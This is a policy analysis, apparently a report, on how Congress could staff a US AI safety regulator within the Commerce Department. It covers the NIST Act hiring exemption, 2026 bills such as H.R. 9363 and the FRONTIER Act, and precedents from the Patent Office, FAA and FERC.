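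The special hiring power is in section 6 of the NIST Act, which Congress amended in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Secretary may appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff "notwithstanding" any law on the appointment, number, classification or compensation of employees. The Secretary may pay them up to the vice president's salary, well above the General Schedule ceiling. The Secretary can therefore hire these staff without competitive ranking, OPM's job categories or the normal pay limit. The section does not mention discipline, dismissal, ethics or vetting, so the ordinary rules on those still apply.

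The authority covers only 15 places, and CAISI must share them with the rest of NIST, which also needs experts in fields such as quantum computing and semiconductors. The authority expires on August 9, 2027. The section makes no provision for people already appointed by then, so a candidate could reasonably ask whether the salary would last. Several bills would raise the cap or postpone the expiry.

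The section also divides the power awkwardly between the Secretary, who holds the authority, and the NIST director, who "shall appoint not more than 15 personnel." Neither provision gives CAISI's director a role. Because the section is in the NIST Act, directly after a sentence about NIST's own staff, it probably could not be used for a regulator under a different under secretary.

Section 6 does not require NIST to report how many of the 15 places it has filled, in which fields, or at what pay. A committee should ask for these figures before it votes to enlarge the authority. If most places are empty, the cap is not limiting CAISI's hiring. If all 15 are full and good candidates are waiting, there is a strong case for raising the cap.

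### The Tech Force and the AI Talent Act

The US Tech Force, now in operation, is the main addition of the past year. OPM announced it in December 2025 and planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for one or two years of federal service. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that OPM advertises, assesses applicants and refers those who qualify, while each agency chooses, hires and pays its own fellows. OPM planned to use Schedule A appointments, which are exempt from the full competitive process but not from security clearances or conflict-of-interest rules.

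OPM circulates the names of Tech Force candidates on shared certificates, which are lists that several agencies can hire from after a single announcement and assessment. A 2016 law permits this. By April 2026, OPM had sent agencies more than 700 names, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

Getting people into their jobs took longer. In May the program's director said agencies had hired about 200 people, of whom roughly 10 had started work (FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*). In a June memo to departments, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) asked them to remove delays caused by interview panels, job classification, confirmation of funding, security checks and onboarding. A ready list of candidates doesn't solve any of these problems. By mid-November the program had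 about 500 engineers, half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

The program only partly suits an AI regulator. The June lists had 911 Tech Force candidates for grade 14 jobs in Washington, all of them data analysts, software engineers or IT project managers. Some could build testing software, but OPM did not select them for skill in evaluating dangerous model capabilities. LawAI finds that the program focuses largely on modernizing government computer systems, though it thinks AI evaluation would fit the program's aims.

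The program's corporate partners are a more serious difficulty. They include OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's public-sector business. Companies can nominate experienced managers to take unpaid leave and join the government, and those managers may keep stock they have earned but not yet received, an arrangement the Justice Department has approved. This may be acceptable at the housing department, but at a body that regulates frontier developers, a manager with unvested stock in one of them would have to stay out of much of the work.

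The AI Talent Act is a bipartisan bill introduced in the House and Senate on December 10, 2025, with Obernolte as a cosponsor. FedScoop's *New bill aims to narrow AI hiring gap between government and industry* reports that it would create a central team at OPM to lead pooled hiring for AI and technology jobs, and agency teams to improve recruiting and assessment. It would also phase out automated self-assessments after five years. Much of this already happens under existing law. OPM runs pooled searches, and the Merit Hiring Plan restricts self-ratings. The bill would not raise anyone's pay, and its main effect would be to make these practices harder for a future administration to drop.

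The America First Policy Institute's "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority is also only a proposal. It would let agency heads or chief AI officers hire up to 20 AI experts each, outside the normal hiring and pay rules. It is modeled on an authority Congress gave the Pentagon in 2003. For Commerce, it would resemble section 6 of the NIST Act, but with slightly more positions and no restriction to NIST.

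### Getting the department's approval

None of these tools removes the need for the department's permission to fill a post. But *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (White House, October 2025), the order that created the strategic hiring committees, contains exceptions that Commerce could use now. Its hiring limits do not apply to a hire whom the head of a cabinet department specifically approves. They also do not apply to positions related to national security, which could cover staff who test whether AI models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. OPM's director can grant further exemptions.

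The order also requires annual staffing plans, which departments may revise when Congress passes new authorizing or appropriations laws. A supportive secretary could therefore clear the way for an AI office within days, but the exceptions do not help an office that the secretary does not want to grow.

### Which obstacles remain

The table compares the tools with the obstacles that they could affect. "No" means that the obstacle stays.

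| Tool | Competitive ranking | Veterans' preference | Degree rules and job categories | Pay ceiling | Department's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire for AI jobs | Removed | Removed | No | No | No |
| Schedule A | Removed | Modified | Removed if OPM agrees | No | No |
| Term appointment | Only with direct hire | Only with direct hire | No | No | No |
| Special salary rate | No | No | No | Raises pay only below the ceiling | No |
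| Critical position pay | No | No | No | Removed for a few posts | No |
| Staff loan from a university or nonprofit | Removed | Removed | Removed | Often avoided | No |
| NIST pay bands and direct hire | Removed for senior scientific posts | Removed for the same posts | Simpler categories | No | No |
| NIST Act, section 6 | Removed | Probably removed | Removed | Raised for up to 15 people | No |
| Tech Force | OPM does the screening | Modified | Limited to OPM's job types | No | No |

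Direct hire already removes competitive ranking and veterans' preference through 2028 for the AI occupations on OPM's list, so neither justifies a new exemption. Congress could write direct hire into statute to keep OPM from ending it early, which would be a much smaller step than an exemption from title 5. Degree rules and poorly fitting job categories are a nuisance, but OPM could fix them by regulation or with a new Schedule A authority.

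Pay is the obstacle the existing tools handle worst. A regulator that needed 40 permanent senior engineers could not use any of these tools to pay them all above the ceiling. It might get critical position pay for a few of them. If it sat inside NIST, it could compete for some of the 15 special places until next August. It could also borrow others for up to four years, as long as they did not work for AI companies. An exemption that lifts the ceiling for a limited number of permanent technical posts would fill this gap.

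The department's approval, the vetting process and the shortage of funded posts also remain, and they need separate provisions on appointing power, clearances and money.

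## Drafting the hiring exemption: what recent AI bills say

In 2022, Congress wrote a clause for hiring technical experts into the Commerce Department outside title 5. The clause was for 15 special positions at NIST, and the AI center bills of 2026 either copy it almost word for word or amend the original. The most generous copy is in section 102 of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026. The exemption is one sentence long and leaves several of its most important words undefined.

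### The standard clause, phrase by phrase

The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have let the Secretary of Commerce appoint "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel" and set their basic pay, up to the vice president's salary. The Secretary could have done this "notwithstanding" section 3104 of title 5 and any other law on the "appointment, number, classification, or compensation of employees."

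In a statute, "notwithstanding" means that the new provision prevails where it conflicts with the laws it refers to. Those laws otherwise still apply. The scope of the exemption therefore depends on which laws relate to those four subjects.

The clause names section 3104 because that section covers similar people. It lets OPM decide how many specially qualified research scientists agencies may employ outside the General Schedule and require its approval for each post. Without the reference, OPM could argue that the center's experts count toward that limit.

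"Appointment" covers the rules on how a person gets a federal job, including public notice, the ranking of applicants and selection from a certificate. Without those rules, the center could approach a researcher directly and make an offer within days, subject to vetting. The clause probably also lifts veterans' preference in hiring, which is in the same chapter of Title 5, but only by implication. The direct-hire statute lists by number the sections it sets aside, including the main ones on veterans' preference. Because the clause is less specific, a cautious personnel office might still apply the preference, and a veteran who was passed over might have grounds for a challenge.

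The clause is a weak basis for hiring foreign researchers. The citizenship rule for competitive jobs comes from an executive order and would not apply to these posts. But Congress's annual spending laws bar agencies from paying most noncitizens who work in the continental United States, with exceptions for some permanent residents. A lawyer could argue that the clause overrides this bar because the bar is a law on compensation, but Congress re-enacts it every year, so it may prevail as the later law. A drafter who wants the center to employ noncitizens should write that into the bill.

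The word "number" lifts statutory limits on how many such people the department may employ, but it provides no money to pay them. The October 2025 order requiring a committee to approve each vacancy would probably still apply, because the Secretary, who would hold the appointing power, takes direction from the president.

"Classification" frees the center from OPM's list of occupations and grades and, together with the exemption on appointment, from OPM's degree requirements.

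"Compensation" covers the General Schedule and its ceiling, but the clause then gives the Secretary power over basic pay only and does not mention bonuses or relocation payments. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* gives the Energy Department a similar power, but expressly allows payments on top of basic pay, up to a limit on the total. An AI center with the Commerce clause would have to pay any recruitment bonus under the ordinary bonus law, with the approvals that law requires.

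### What the clause leaves in force

As under NIST's clause, title 5's rules on discipline and dismissal still apply. Most competitive-service employees gain the right to appeal a dismissal after one year, while most excepted-service employees gain it after two years of continuous service, or one year if they have veterans' preference. An exempt evaluator without that preference would therefore have weaker protection than a competitive-service colleague during the second year, and roughly the same protection after that.

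Whistleblower protection also continues. The main statute covers most excepted employees and protects applicants. Exempt staff keep their retirement, health insurance and leave because they are still federal employees.

The criminal law that bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest does not concern any of the four subjects, so it applies in full. It is less clear that two other laws still apply. Title 5's ban on appointing relatives is, read literally, a law on appointment, and the criminal ban on accepting a private supplement to a federal salary is a law on compensation. The merit system principles raise the same difficulty because one of them governs how agencies select people.

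A court would probably not accept that Congress repealed an anti-corruption law by implication, but the center's lawyers should not have to predict what a court would do. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence stating that nothing in the clause affects the merit system principles, the ban on prohibited personnel practices, the ban on hiring relatives or the federal ethics laws.

Congress has an older, narrower formula that avoids much of this. Many statutes let an agency appoint staff without regard to the title 5 provisions "governing appointments in the competitive service," or to those on classification and General Schedule pay. Because this wording names the rules it lifts, a reader can assume that the rest apply. A drafter who used it would also have to state a pay ceiling and override section 5373 of title 5, which limits the salaries that agency heads can set. Otherwise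 that limit would still apply to the center's staff, even though they were exempt from the General Schedule.

The Energy Department's clause, by contrast, lets an under secretary appoint people "without regard to civil service laws." The clause applies that phrase only to making appointments and setting pay, so it probably does not let the department dismiss people without the usual procedures, even though "civil service laws" could include the rules on dismissal.

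### How the bills compare

The House Science Committee's substitute text for the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would put the renamed center inside NIST and give it its own copy of the hiring exemption clause. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April 2026, has no separate clause for the center. It would extend NIST's existing authority by two years and leave the limit of 15 unchanged.

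Senator Young's bill, S. 3952, also relies on NIST. It would establish the center within the institute, and a separate section would expand NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts.

The table compares the House texts with current law. The last column shows how long the hiring power lasts, which can differ from how long the center lasts.

| Text | Staff covered | Cap | Pay limit | Funding | Hiring power ends |
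|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Act, section 6 (current law) | Scientific, engineering and professional | 15 across NIST | Vice president's salary | NIST's budget | August 9, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Same | None | Same | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | Three years after enactment |
| H.R. 9363 substitute | Same | 15 | Same | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | Five years after enactment |
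| H.R. 8516 | Same, through NIST's clause | 15 across NIST | Same | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | August 9, 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No exemption | Not applicable | Ordinary federal pay | A registration fee | Not applicable |

Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized amounts. If each employee cost $250,000 a year and the center spent nothing on computing, the June draft would have funded 400 people, all of whom could have been exempt if they did qualifying work. H.R. 9363 would fund 80 people, of whom 15 could be exempt. H.R. 8516 would fund 40 people for one year only, and the center would compete with NIST's other laboratories for the institute's 15 exempt positions.

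The centers would also do different work. The June draft required its center to license the organizations that audit AI developers, review their findings and receive reports of safety incidents. Neither H.R. 9363 nor H.R. 8516 gives its center regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. A cap of 15 is easier to defend for a body that runs voluntary evaluations, although Obernolte tried to remove the cap for that kind of body too. When the sponsors split up the June draft, they kept the hiring clause with the evaluation center and moved the regulatory duties to a bill that has no such clause.

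Another weakness of H.R. 8516 is that its hiring power would end in August 2029, while its center would last six years from enactment. If the bill became law in 2027, the center would operate until 2033, without the exemption for its last four years.

H.R. 9363 invites the Secretary to study whether the center should become a separate Commerce agency or join another one. The bill's hiring clause is in the section that creates the center, so Congress could move the two together. Under H.R. 8516, the center relies on NIST's hiring authority, so it would probably lose the exemption if it left NIST.

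The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a different approach to pay in its 2024 model bill. One commentator read the bill as allowing faster hiring and salaries of up to 150% of base pay. A percentage rule raises each employee's maximum salary in proportion to base pay, whereas the NIST clause lets the Secretary pay a junior engineer as much as the chief scientist. If the base is a General Schedule salary, someone must still assign each job a grade, so the bill could not lift the classification rules completely.

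### The FRONTIER Act's silence on staffing

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act assigns most of the work to the new Under Secretary but has no section that establishes, funds or staffs an office for that official.

The three sets of regulations due within 180 days cover developers' safety plans, the licensing of independent verification organizations, and the changes to a model or safety plan that trigger new disclosures. The Under Secretary would also have to set up two confidential reporting systems in the same period.

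The ongoing work would also need technical staff. The Under Secretary must review every incident report that a developer submits. Large developers must report on the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the largest must have a licensed organization assess them at least twice a year. If a federal or state attorney general complains that a company has redacted too much of an assessment, the Under Secretary has 30 days to rule on the complaint.

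Emergency orders would be the hardest test of the department's technical staffing. After consulting the Under Secretary, the Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order quickly, but it would generally lapse after 45 days. If the developer demanded a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order there and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. A federal court could then review a final order. A department without its own evaluators would have to find them elsewhere or defend the order on evidence that its staff could not properly assess.

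The bill allows the Under Secretary to form expert panels to advise on licenses but does not authorize paying the experts. It requires verification organizations to describe their assessors' technical qualifications, and sets no comparable requirement for the officials who judge those organizations. Congress's audit agency would report every year on the market for verification organizations, but not on whether the regulator had enough staff to oversee them.

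The regulator's only dedicated income is a fee on large developers to cover the cost of their registration. Unlike the June draft, the bill does not let the regulator spend the fees it collects. Under general federal law, an agency must pay such fees into the Treasury unless a statute allows it to keep them, so without an appropriation the fee might not even pay for the registration staff.

The Under Secretary could still employ staff. Title 5 lets departments hire the staff that Congress funds, and Commerce could assign existing employees or use direct hire for AI jobs. But the new office would start with ordinary pay limits and whatever money the department could spare. Even the Under Secretary's salary is unspecified, whereas Title 15 of the U.S. Code sets one for the under secretary who runs NIST.

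In a November summary of a revised bill, Trahan promises an Office of AI Security within Commerce, which would supply the missing provision establishing an office. Without an appropriation or a hiring clause, the office would still have most of the July bill's staffing problem. To solve it, the revised bill would need to authorize funding, let the office keep its fees, and name the office in any exemption, since NIST's authority would probably not cover it.

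### Wording that changes who can be hired

OPM reserves the term "professional" for jobs that require the knowledge taught in a degree in a particular field, such as computer scientist, economist or lawyer. It usually classifies policy analysts, personnel specialists and information technology specialists as "administrative." If Commerce's lawyers adopted OPM's meaning, the center could use the clause to hire an economist but not the analyst who drafts its rules. A self-taught security researcher would have to qualify as scientific or engineering staff.

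The lawyers could choose a looser meaning, since the clause sets aside the classification laws that OPM's distinction is based on. Congress could remove the doubt by covering all "officers and employees," but that would make political hiring easier and also exempt press officers and receptionists, whom the government can hire under the normal rules. It would be better to define the exemption by the type of work, for example by covering staff who evaluate AI systems, write technical rules or review developers' safety plans.

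In both the June draft and H.R. 9363, the sentence that grants the exemption lets the Secretary appoint technical personnel without requiring that they work at the center. H.R. 9363 caps these appointments at 15. The June draft had no cap, so a secretary could have claimed the power to hire any number of scientists outside title 5 for any Commerce bureau. A court would probably read the authority as covering only the center, because the rest of the section concerns only the center. Adding "for the Center" after "personnel" would make that limit explicit.

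The cap in H.R. 9363 has the opposite fault. It lets the Secretary appoint no more than 15 people "under this subsection," but the same subsection contains the ordinary power to appoint the center's staff. Read literally, the bill would limit the whole center to 15 employees, which is hard to reconcile with $20 million a year. The NIST clause also places its cap next to a general appointing power, and NIST employs thousands of people. But the cap in the U.S. Code applies to appointments by NIST's director, while the general power belongs to the Secretary. H.R. 9363 gives both powers to the Secretary, so its cap can't be read as separate on that basis. Replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would confine the cap to the exempt experts.

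Both caps could be read as limiting either the number of people employed at one time or the total number of appointments made over the life of the authority. Under the second reading, if 15 experts joined and five left after two years, the center could not replace them. Most technical staff will probably not stay long, so this difference could matter more than the size of the cap. Adding the phrase "at any one time" would let the center fill the vacancies.

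Without a cap, the center can exempt as many technical staff as its budget allows, even if they make up most of its workforce. That suits a body whose main job is to test models, but it also lets a department create a large workforce outside the normal rules before Congress has seen how the power works. A fixed cap, such as 15 employees, becomes more restrictive each time Congress adds money, while a cap set as a share of the center's staff would grow with its budget.

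### What happens when the authority expires

A sunset clause can end the power to make new appointments or end the center. NIST's sunset clause applies only to the hiring authority. The June draft and H.R. 9363 would end the whole section that creates the center, including its duties, its funding authorization and the legal basis for its experts' salaries.

This would have made recruiting seriously harder under the June draft. A researcher who joined a year after enactment would have had at most two years before the center's legal basis expired. If that person had no veterans' preference, they would have gained the right to appeal a dismissal at about the same time. The sunset's text also would not have ended developers' duty to send incident reports to the center's director.

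By contrast, the draft would have deleted both the cap and the expiry date from NIST's own hiring clause. That change was outside the center's section, so the three-year sunset would not have applied to it, and NIST could have kept hiring any number of technical experts outside the usual law after the center closed. This permanent authority would have been the draft's most lasting change to federal hiring.

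Permanent authority makes a job offer more credible, but it means Congress no longer has to review how the department has used the power before renewing it. A long sunset that applies only to new appointments can preserve that review without threatening people who have already accepted jobs. The text should state that anyone appointed before the expiry date keeps the appointment and the salary. Neither NIST's clause nor the copies of it include this protection.

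Congress would also need figures to decide whether to renew the exemption. The June draft and H.R. 9363 both require an annual report on gaps in the center's talent, with recommendations for filling them. Neither requires the report to include the number of exempt appointments, the salaries paid, how long people stayed or how many posts were left empty. Those figures would show whether the exemption had brought in experts the center could not otherwise have hired.

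## Deciding who controls hiring: the department or the regulator

The AI center bills of 2026 would let the Secretary of Commerce hire staff for the center without following parts of title 5. The head of the center would answer for its evaluations and deadlines but would have no power to appoint anyone, so the department would still control staffing.

Under the June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary would have appointed the center's director and then everyone else "at such time as their respective services may become necessary," as judged by the Secretary. The Secretary would also have held the exempt power to appoint technical experts and set their pay. One sentence in NIST's existing clause both sets a cap of 15 and has NIST's director appoint the experts. By striking that sentence, the draft would have removed the only role the clause gives a bureau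 head along with the cap.

The substitute for H.R. 9363 in the U.S. House of Representatives would also give the department control over hiring. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the center's director through the under secretary who runs NIST, and could appoint staff "as the Secretary determines necessary." The text does not require the Secretary to ask the director whom the center needs.

Both texts still make the director responsible for the work. In the June draft, the director would have reviewed every incident report from developers, licensed the audit organizations, and set and spent the center's fees. A director without appointing power could use that money to pay contractors, but contractors cannot make binding decisions about a company. Both texts let the director bypass the department to send assessments to the National Security Council, but not to hire staff.

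The annual report to Congress on talent gaps is another weak point. The June draft assigned it to the director, but H.R. 9363 assigns it to the Secretary, who could leave the posts empty and would also be responsible for explaining why.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no hiring exemption, but its chain of control is similar. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security, although the president appoints the department's other under secretaries with the Senate's consent. Because the bill does not say who appoints the Under Secretary's staff, that power would stay with the Secretary as head of the department.

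### What a Secretary could do with the power

A supportive Secretary could delegate the exempt power to the director in the center's first week. The center would then hire much as an autonomous regulator does, but the next Secretary could cancel the delegation with a memo.

A Secretary who did not want the center to grow could make no appointments. Both texts say that the Secretary "shall have the authority" to appoint experts, which permits appointments but does not require them. A court would be unlikely to intervene, because a candidate has no right to the job and the director works for the Secretary.

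The Secretary could also appoint people the director considered unqualified, or offer a strong candidate a salary so low that they would refuse it. After hiring someone, the department could temporarily assign them to another bureau, as Commerce did when it assigned export-control agents to Secretary Lutnick's security detail.

A Secretary may have good reasons for such choices: the department may be short of money, or the Secretary may think that export controls need the engineers more. But the Secretary could lawfully use the exemption for other priorities, or not at all, even though Congress would have passed it to staff the regulator. Congress has written different arrangements for three agencies inside departments.

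### The Patent and Trademark Office

The Patent and Trademark Office is part of Commerce, and until 1999 the law governing it resembled the 2026 bills. The Secretary could take over any of the office's functions and appointed nearly all its staff "upon the nomination of the Commissioner" who ran it. Neither AI center text gives the center's head that right to nominate staff.

Applicants' fees pay for the office, and in the 1990s many applicants thought it was slow and its managers had too little control over it. Congress considered turning it into a government corporation. In November 1999, it instead passed a law that kept the office in the Commerce Department and gave its director control over most management decisions.

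Under *Title 35* of the U.S. Code, the Patent and Trademark Office is subject to the "policy direction" of the Secretary of Commerce but has "independent control of its budget allocations and expenditures, personnel decisions and processes." The Secretary can therefore direct the office's patent policy, within the law, but cannot require it to get the department's approval for each job offer.

Other provisions help the director use that independence. Under the U.S. Code, the director appoints whatever staff he or she "considers necessary" and defines their titles and duties. The office is exempt from any "administratively or statutorily imposed limitation on positions or personnel." But its staff remain subject to title 5, so the ordinary hiring and pay rules still govern most jobs.

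The Secretary still appoints the deputy director, whom the director nominates, and the two commissioners who run the patent and trademark operations for five-year terms. The law exempts the commissioners from title 5's chapters on appointment, classification and pay. The director fills the office's ordinary posts, which don't have this exemption.

The 1999 law also transferred shared Commerce employees to the office if the office paid for a major part of their work or if they spent at least half their time supporting it. The office can still buy services and borrow staff from other agencies that consent, and reimburse them, under another section of the U.S. Code. An AI regulator that gained control of its hiring but had no personnel specialists would need a similar provision.

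Control over hiring did not solve the patent office's staffing problems. GAO reported in 2007 that the office had lost nearly one patent examiner for every two it hired between 2002 and 2006. Examiners told GAO that production targets were a main reason for leaving, which is a management problem rather than departmental interference. The office's hiring plans also depended on its budget and on how many new examiners it could train.

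The office's autonomy has also left room for favoritism in hiring. In 2014 Commerce's inspector general found that a senior official at the office had intervened to create an extra job for a close relative's partner. Title 5's hiring rules applied throughout, so the case suggests that an autonomous regulator needs outside audits even when it keeps the ordinary hiring rules.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

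Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, freedom from title 5 personnel rules in one law and from the department's control over personnel in another about a year later.

The FAA was years late in modernizing air traffic control, and its leaders blamed the government's hiring and purchasing rules. In November 1995, Congress used an appropriations act to order a new personnel system, according to *Chapter 71 Rights*, a page from the controllers' union, NATCA. *49 USC 40122* directs the FAA's administrator to build that system "notwithstanding the provisions of title 5 and other Federal personnel laws." The system must allow "greater flexibility in the hiring, training, compensation, and location of personnel." Title 5 does not apply to it, except for listed provisions, including those on whistleblower protection and veterans' preference.

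This clause is far broader than the one in the AI bills. It covers the whole workforce and requires the administrator to design a replacement for the rules it removes. It also lists the title 5 protections that still apply, so readers don't have to infer them from a list of the subjects exempted.

In October 1996, Congress made the administrator the final authority on appointing and employing FAA staff, other than political appointees. Under *49 USC 106*, the administrator "shall not be required to coordinate, submit for approval or concurrence" on those matters. If Congress had passed only the 1995 law, the Secretary of Transportation could have kept reviewing appointments under the new system. A House bill in the same Congress would have gone further and re-established the agency with its own Federal Aviation Board.

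When Congress lifted the old pay rules, which had kept salaries out of union bargaining, the controllers' union could negotiate pay for the first time. This surprised people who had expected the exemption to strengthen management. The U.S. Code's *Federal Aviation Administration personnel management system* also requires the administrator to negotiate with the unions over changes to the system itself. A small AI regulator may never have a union, but a drafter who lifts the pay rules for a whole workforce should decide whether pay becomes open to union bargaining.

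GAO found in 2003 that the FAA had not collected the data needed to show whether its personnel reforms had worked. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the reforms had not brought the expected savings or efficiency. The FAA's personnel costs had nearly doubled since 1996, while its workforce had shrunk slightly. Inflation accounts for part of that increase, and there is no similar agency that kept the old rules to compare the FAA with.

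The FAA also remained short of controllers. In 2023 the inspector general found that 20 of its 26 most critical facilities were below the agency's own staffing threshold. Training a controller takes years, and neither law created more places at the training academy. An AI regulator might fill its jobs more easily because it would hire people who already had the skills, but it too would need senior staff to supervise them.

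### The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission

When Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, President Carter wanted the new Secretary to control energy pricing. Many members did not want one political official to set the terms of the gas and electricity markets, so Congress gave those decisions to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a five-member body inside the department.

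FERC's statute separates its staff from the Department of Energy more completely than the Patent Office's law separates that office's staff from its parent department. FERC's chairman selects and appoints its staff and sets their pay. The commission's members and employees "shall not be responsible to or subject to the supervision or direction of" anyone in the rest of the department. The Secretary of Energy must still provide the support and facilities that FERC decides it needs.

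FERC at first had to set pay within the General Schedule, so it competed with utilities and energy traders for engineers and analysts while offering ordinary federal salaries. In late 2020, Congress let the chairman set pay outside the General Schedule for a category of staff, if the chairman first certified publicly that existing pay was too low to attract or keep them. Congress presumably added this power because control over appointments had not been enough to fill the jobs.

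FERC also shows how a department can influence a regulator without controlling its staff. The Secretary of Energy may propose a rule and set a deadline for the commission to act on it. Secretary Chris Wright used that power in October 2025 to make FERC consider how large electricity users, such as data centers, connect to the grid. FERC's own employees analyzed the proposal, and its commissioners decided what to do.

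The table compares the three agencies with the AI center that both House texts describe.

| Body | Does title 5 govern hiring and pay? | Who controls staffing? | Who can remove its head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI center, June draft and H.R. 9363 | Not for technical experts | Secretary of Commerce | Probably the Secretary, who appoints the director |
| Patent and Trademark Office | Yes, for most staff | The director, except for a few senior posts | President |
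| Federal Aviation Administration | Mostly no | The administrator, except for political appointees | President |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Yes, except for pay in certified categories | The chairman | President, but by statute only for cause |

In the earlier four-cell table, the AI center belongs at the bottom left, the FAA at the bottom right, and the Patent Office at the top right. FERC also started at the top right, but the 2020 law moved it partway down.

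### Hiring freezes and budgets

An agency that is independent of its department is still subject to the president's limits on hiring. President Trump's freeze of January 2025 covered executive agencies however they were funded, with exceptions for work such as national security and public safety. The following month he told agencies to plan on hiring no more than one person for every four who left. An October 2025 order then required a committee in each agency to approve vacancies.

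The Patent Office has an unusually strong argument against a hiring freeze, because its law rules out any "administratively" imposed limit on its positions, and a freeze looks like such a limit. The government could reply that Congress meant only the numerical staffing ceilings that budget officials set, or that a temporary halt in hiring does not limit the number of posts. In practice, a director whom the president can fire is unlikely to take the question to court.

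A grant of autonomy may offer an agency little protection in a government-wide reduction. The FAA administrator has legal authority over the agency's employment, but the administration still dismissed some of its probationary employees in February 2025. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the number at fewer than 400.

A law that requires an agency to hire protects it more than a law that only allows it to hire. An executive order cannot cancel a statutory duty, although a president can still delay compliance. In 2024, Congress required the FAA to set its yearly target for new controllers at the largest number its academy could train. An AI bill could likewise require the regulator to fill a minimum number of technical posts by a certain date, as long as Congress provided the money.

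Drafters can also reduce the number of approvals by having the statute treat the regulator's director as an agency head for presidential hiring orders. The regulator could then run its own hiring committee instead of applying to the department's. The president's limits would still apply, but the department could not add a second review.

A bureau's budget can restrict its hiring even if no personnel rule does. Commerce and the White House budget office decide how much to request for a bureau, and Congress decides how much to give it. Fee income can be restricted too. The Patent Office can spend its fees only as annual appropriations allow, and automatic spending cuts in 2013 kept it from using nearly $150 million that applicants had paid. The June draft would have let the director of its AI center spend fees without further appropriation, putting the center in a stronger position than the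 Patent Office.

FERC's statute offers another form of protection. When the Energy Department sends its budget request to Congress, it must show how much the commission asked for and include the commission's own assessment of its needs. The department can still cut the commission's request, but Congress can see the cut. The same requirement would suit CAISI, whose budget has stayed flat for years while outsiders have had to guess what the center thought it needed.

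### Who may appoint officers

The Constitution's Appointments Clause limits how much hiring power Congress can give a bureau director. The president appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who have significant legal authority but work under someone more senior. Ordinary employees fall outside the clause, so a bureau director may appoint them.

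The 1999 law probably broke this rule. It let the Patent Office's director, who is not the head of a department, appoint the administrative judges who decide whether patents are valid. In 2007 a law professor pointed out that these judges were probably officers, and Congress returned their appointment to the Secretary of Commerce the next year.

The judges' power then caused a second problem. They could cancel a patent without review by any Senate-confirmed official. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an inferior officer could not make the executive branch's final decision in such cases. The Court fixed this by letting the director, whom the Senate confirms, review the judges' decisions.

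The director of an AI regulator could therefore probably appoint the engineers who test models, the analysts who read safety plans and the staff who draft rules. Someone who could grant or revoke a license for the government might well be an officer, so the Secretary should appoint that person, and a Senate-confirmed official should be able to review that person's decisions. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would license verification organizations and rule on complaints about redactions. Since the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, a clause that made those rulings final would invite a challenge under *Arthrex*.

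### Who may remove the regulator's head

A drafter can probably no longer protect the regulator's independence by letting the president remove its head only for cause. President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the causes listed in its statute. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the statute's restriction on removal violated the separation of powers. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions.

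The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* would apply to almost any AI regulator with binding powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated issuing regulations on private conduct, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as exercises of executive power, so the officials who lead such work must be removable at will. The report describes similar removal protections at other commissions, including FERC, as precarious. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI office would not share.

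The decision concerns the president's power over officials, so it still leaves room for personnel autonomy, which concerns the Secretary's power over a bureau. The president can already remove the director of the Patent Office at will and by law need only notify both houses of Congress. Neither the Patent Office's control of its own hiring nor the FAA administrator's ever depended on protection from removal.

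Who appoints the regulator's head matters more. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have recognized since the early nineteenth century that the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official, unless a statute provides otherwise. If the Secretary appoints the director, as both AI center texts provide, the Secretary can fire a director who makes unwelcome hires, so giving the director the power to appoint staff would achieve little. If the president appointed the director with the Senate's consent, only the president could dismiss the director, and the Senate would have a say in the replacement.

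The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court in *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may still limit the removal of inferior officers, or what the ruling means for the job protection of career civil servants. Lawfare also finds the majority silent on both groups, but sees language in the opinion that a later court could extend to them. A drafter should therefore avoid a design that works only if the regulator's senior staff have secure tenure.

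### The case for each kind of control

The main argument for department control is accountability. Congress and voters can hold one Secretary responsible for everything Commerce does. If the AI regulator hires badly, or staffs itself with people who share one view of the technology, a Secretary without control over staffing would be blamed but unable to fix the problem. This argument is stronger for a body that can help stop a product's release than for one that publishes test results.

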